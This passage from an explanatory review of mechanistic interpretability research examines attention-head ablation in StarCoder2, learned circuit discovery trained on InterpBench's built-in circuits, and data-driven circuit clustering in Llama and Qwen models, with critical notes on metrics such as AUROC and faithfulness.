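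These results are modest, and the study doesn't compare them with the probability StarCoder2 gives its own answer, which requires neither extra computation nor knowing the right answer. As with the memorization classifiers, differences in the text could also explain some of the accuracy. If completions are harder in certain kinds of code, and that code produces recognisable maps, the classifier can do better than chance without detecting anything that went wrong inside the model.

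In the next experiment, the researchers changed the models themselves by setting the output of some attention heads to zero. For each task, they ranked heads by SHAP value, which measures how strongly a head's clusters pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect", and zeroed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked heads. They tested this on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The largest gain was on the end-of-line task with the 15B model, where the number of correct completions rose by 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000 completions, the figure given in the study's abstract. For strings, the largest gain was 112, with the 3B model.

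The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, because a good model is right more than half the time. Suppose that removing the heads corrects a share a of the wrong completions and spoils a share b of the right ones, with a − b = 0.271. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, its accuracy changes by

0.2a − 0.8b = 0.054 − 0.6b

The gain is then at most 5.4 points, and accuracy falls if more than 9% of the correct completions become incorrect. The 271 is also the best result from many combinations of task, model and number of heads, so some of it is probably luck.

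Removing heads from either end of the SHAP ranking could improve accuracy, so a high SHAP value does not show that a head helps the model answer correctly. The value measures only how informative the head's attention pattern is about the outcome.

Performance collapsed when the researchers removed too many heads from either end of the ranking. In the 3B model, which has 720 heads, every completion on the end-of-line task was wrong after they removed 400 heads from the top or 200 from the bottom. On the strings task, the same happened after they removed 200 from the top or 100 from the bottom. Removing random heads, or heads with SHAP values near zero, caused only a gradual decline. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the clusters help to find important heads. A stricter control would remove random heads from the same layers, since damage to some layers may be worse than damage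 to others.

The researchers suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads might settle the competition, and removing many might break the last working circuit. They say this explanation needs more research, and their experiments don't identify any circuits.

### Learning circuits from models built to contain them

A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce one behaviour on its own. To find one, researchers describe the network as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes and the pathways between them as edges. They then look for the edges that the behaviour depends on, usually starting a new search for each model and task. ACDC, a common method, tries removing each edge in turn and restores it if the output changes too much.

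Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train a single network on known circuits from many pairs of models and tasks, then use it to predict the circuit in a new pair. This method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), extends labels from a seed set as the BERT classifier did, but nobody labels the examples by eye. Most of the labels come from a benchmark by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, who build small transformers to contain a chosen circuit:

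1. They write a short program and use software called Tracr to translate it into the weights of a transformer. They then know exactly which parts carry out the program, but most of the weights are zero, which is unlike any normally trained network.
2. They train a new, more realistic transformer to give the same outputs.
3. During training, they replace the activation of a circuit part with its value on another input. The new transformer has to respond exactly as the Tracr version does to the same replacement.
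4. They also replace activations outside the circuit, and the output has to stay the same.

Suppose a program computes 3x + 2, and one part of the circuit holds 3x. For x = 1, the output is 5. If the researchers replace that part's value with 12, its value for x = 4, the output should become 14. If they replace the value of a part outside the circuit, the output should remain 5. The researchers choose the labels beforehand and use these interventions to make the transformer fit them, not to discover them.

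For each edge, GCL receives the activations on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, along with gradients that estimate how a change would affect the result. Related edges then exchange information, a process called message passing, because one edge's importance can depend on another. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the effects of corrupting each edge alone and δ₁₂ is the effect of corrupting both, their interaction is

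I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

For example, if two edges can replace each other, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, but corrupting both might lower the score by 1. Testing the edges separately would make both look irrelevant.

Tan and colleagues trained GCL on 25 pairs of models and tasks and tested it on 16 others. As a precaution, they grouped pairs with matching programs or circuits and never split a group between training and test. The 25 training pairs form only seven groups, so GCL had few different examples to learn from. The test was also demanding because its largest graph has 1,520 edges, while the largest training graph has 262.

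GCL's median AUROC was 0.946, or 0.926 without message passing. AUROC here is the chance that a circuit edge ranks above an edge outside the circuit. The August 2026 version of the paper reported 0.902 and 0.825, but the 0.902 was the best held-out score among 14 configurations, and choosing a configuration by its test score tends to overstate performance. The 0.946 comes from a later version, in which the configuration was selected from 46 using only the training pairs. Selecting by test score would have given 0.962.

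A method can have a high AUROC and still make many errors when circuits are small. Suppose a graph has 250 edges, 15 of them in the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.946, about 13 of the other 235 edges rank above the average circuit edge, so half of the top 15 edges could easily be wrong. The next table gives the median precision and recall when each method can select at most as many edges as the true circuit has. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each edge from gradients and, like ACDC, don't need known circuits to learn from.

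| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The median circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, so GCL does far better than chance on models and tasks it wasn't trained on. Message passing clearly helps. But the established methods find more of the circuit, and GCL takes no less compute than EAP on a new case, so for now there is little practical reason to prefer GCL.

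The unseen models also closely resemble the training models. Each is a small transformer that runs one program, without the normalisation layers that ordinary language models use. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting because there is no established way to obtain the true circuit of an ordinary model.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) works on ordinary models because it does not need a true circuit. It learns to convert a small model's circuit scores into scores for a larger model, and evaluates them by how well the selected circuit preserves the larger model's behaviour. Transfer worked best from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, and was weaker across larger size gaps and in Qwen-2.5 models.

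### How intervention labels differ from human ones

Annotators must use judgement to decide whether a blurry attention map is diagonal, but researchers can measure whether corrupting an edge changes the network's output. Anyone who repeats the measurement on the same model and inputs should get the same answer. Like an ablation, the measurement also tests what the network does. Annotators' shared habits can't directly distort a label produced this way, but the researchers' choice of intervention can.

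Gupta and colleagues found that the replacement value matters even in models built to contain a known circuit. When they replaced activations with their average, only parts of the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, parts outside it did too. They acknowledge that their circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. The Delft team also removed heads by zeroing them in its StarCoder2 experiment.

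More than one circuit may pass the same intervention test. In the GCL comparison, Subnetwork Probing, applied to edges, found circuits that preserved the models' behaviour much better than GCL's did, but it identified the known circuit only about as well as GCL. Some of the edges it chose were sufficient for the behaviour but were not the ones the researchers had built in. In an ordinary model, where the circuit is not known in advance, nobody could tell these two kinds of edges apart.

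Human judgement also comes in through the definition of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when a dataset mixes two mechanisms. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and "empty" means that every part has been corrupted. A score of 1 matches the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they looked for circuits on addition, on questions about which object is in which box, and on an even mixture of the two.

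| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and box circuits each fail on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit shares 15% of its edges only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit could easily mistake it for a single mechanism that both tasks share.

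The same can happen within a task that people would give a single name. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the seven pairs without transfer are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

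To address this, Rai and colleagues cluster the inputs by which edges matter for each one, then find a circuit for each cluster. In all seven of those pairs, the clusters largely separated the two variants, although the researchers had set the number of clusters to the known number of variants. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of inputs. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses, and a person still has to read the examples or study the circuit to work out what each cluster represents.
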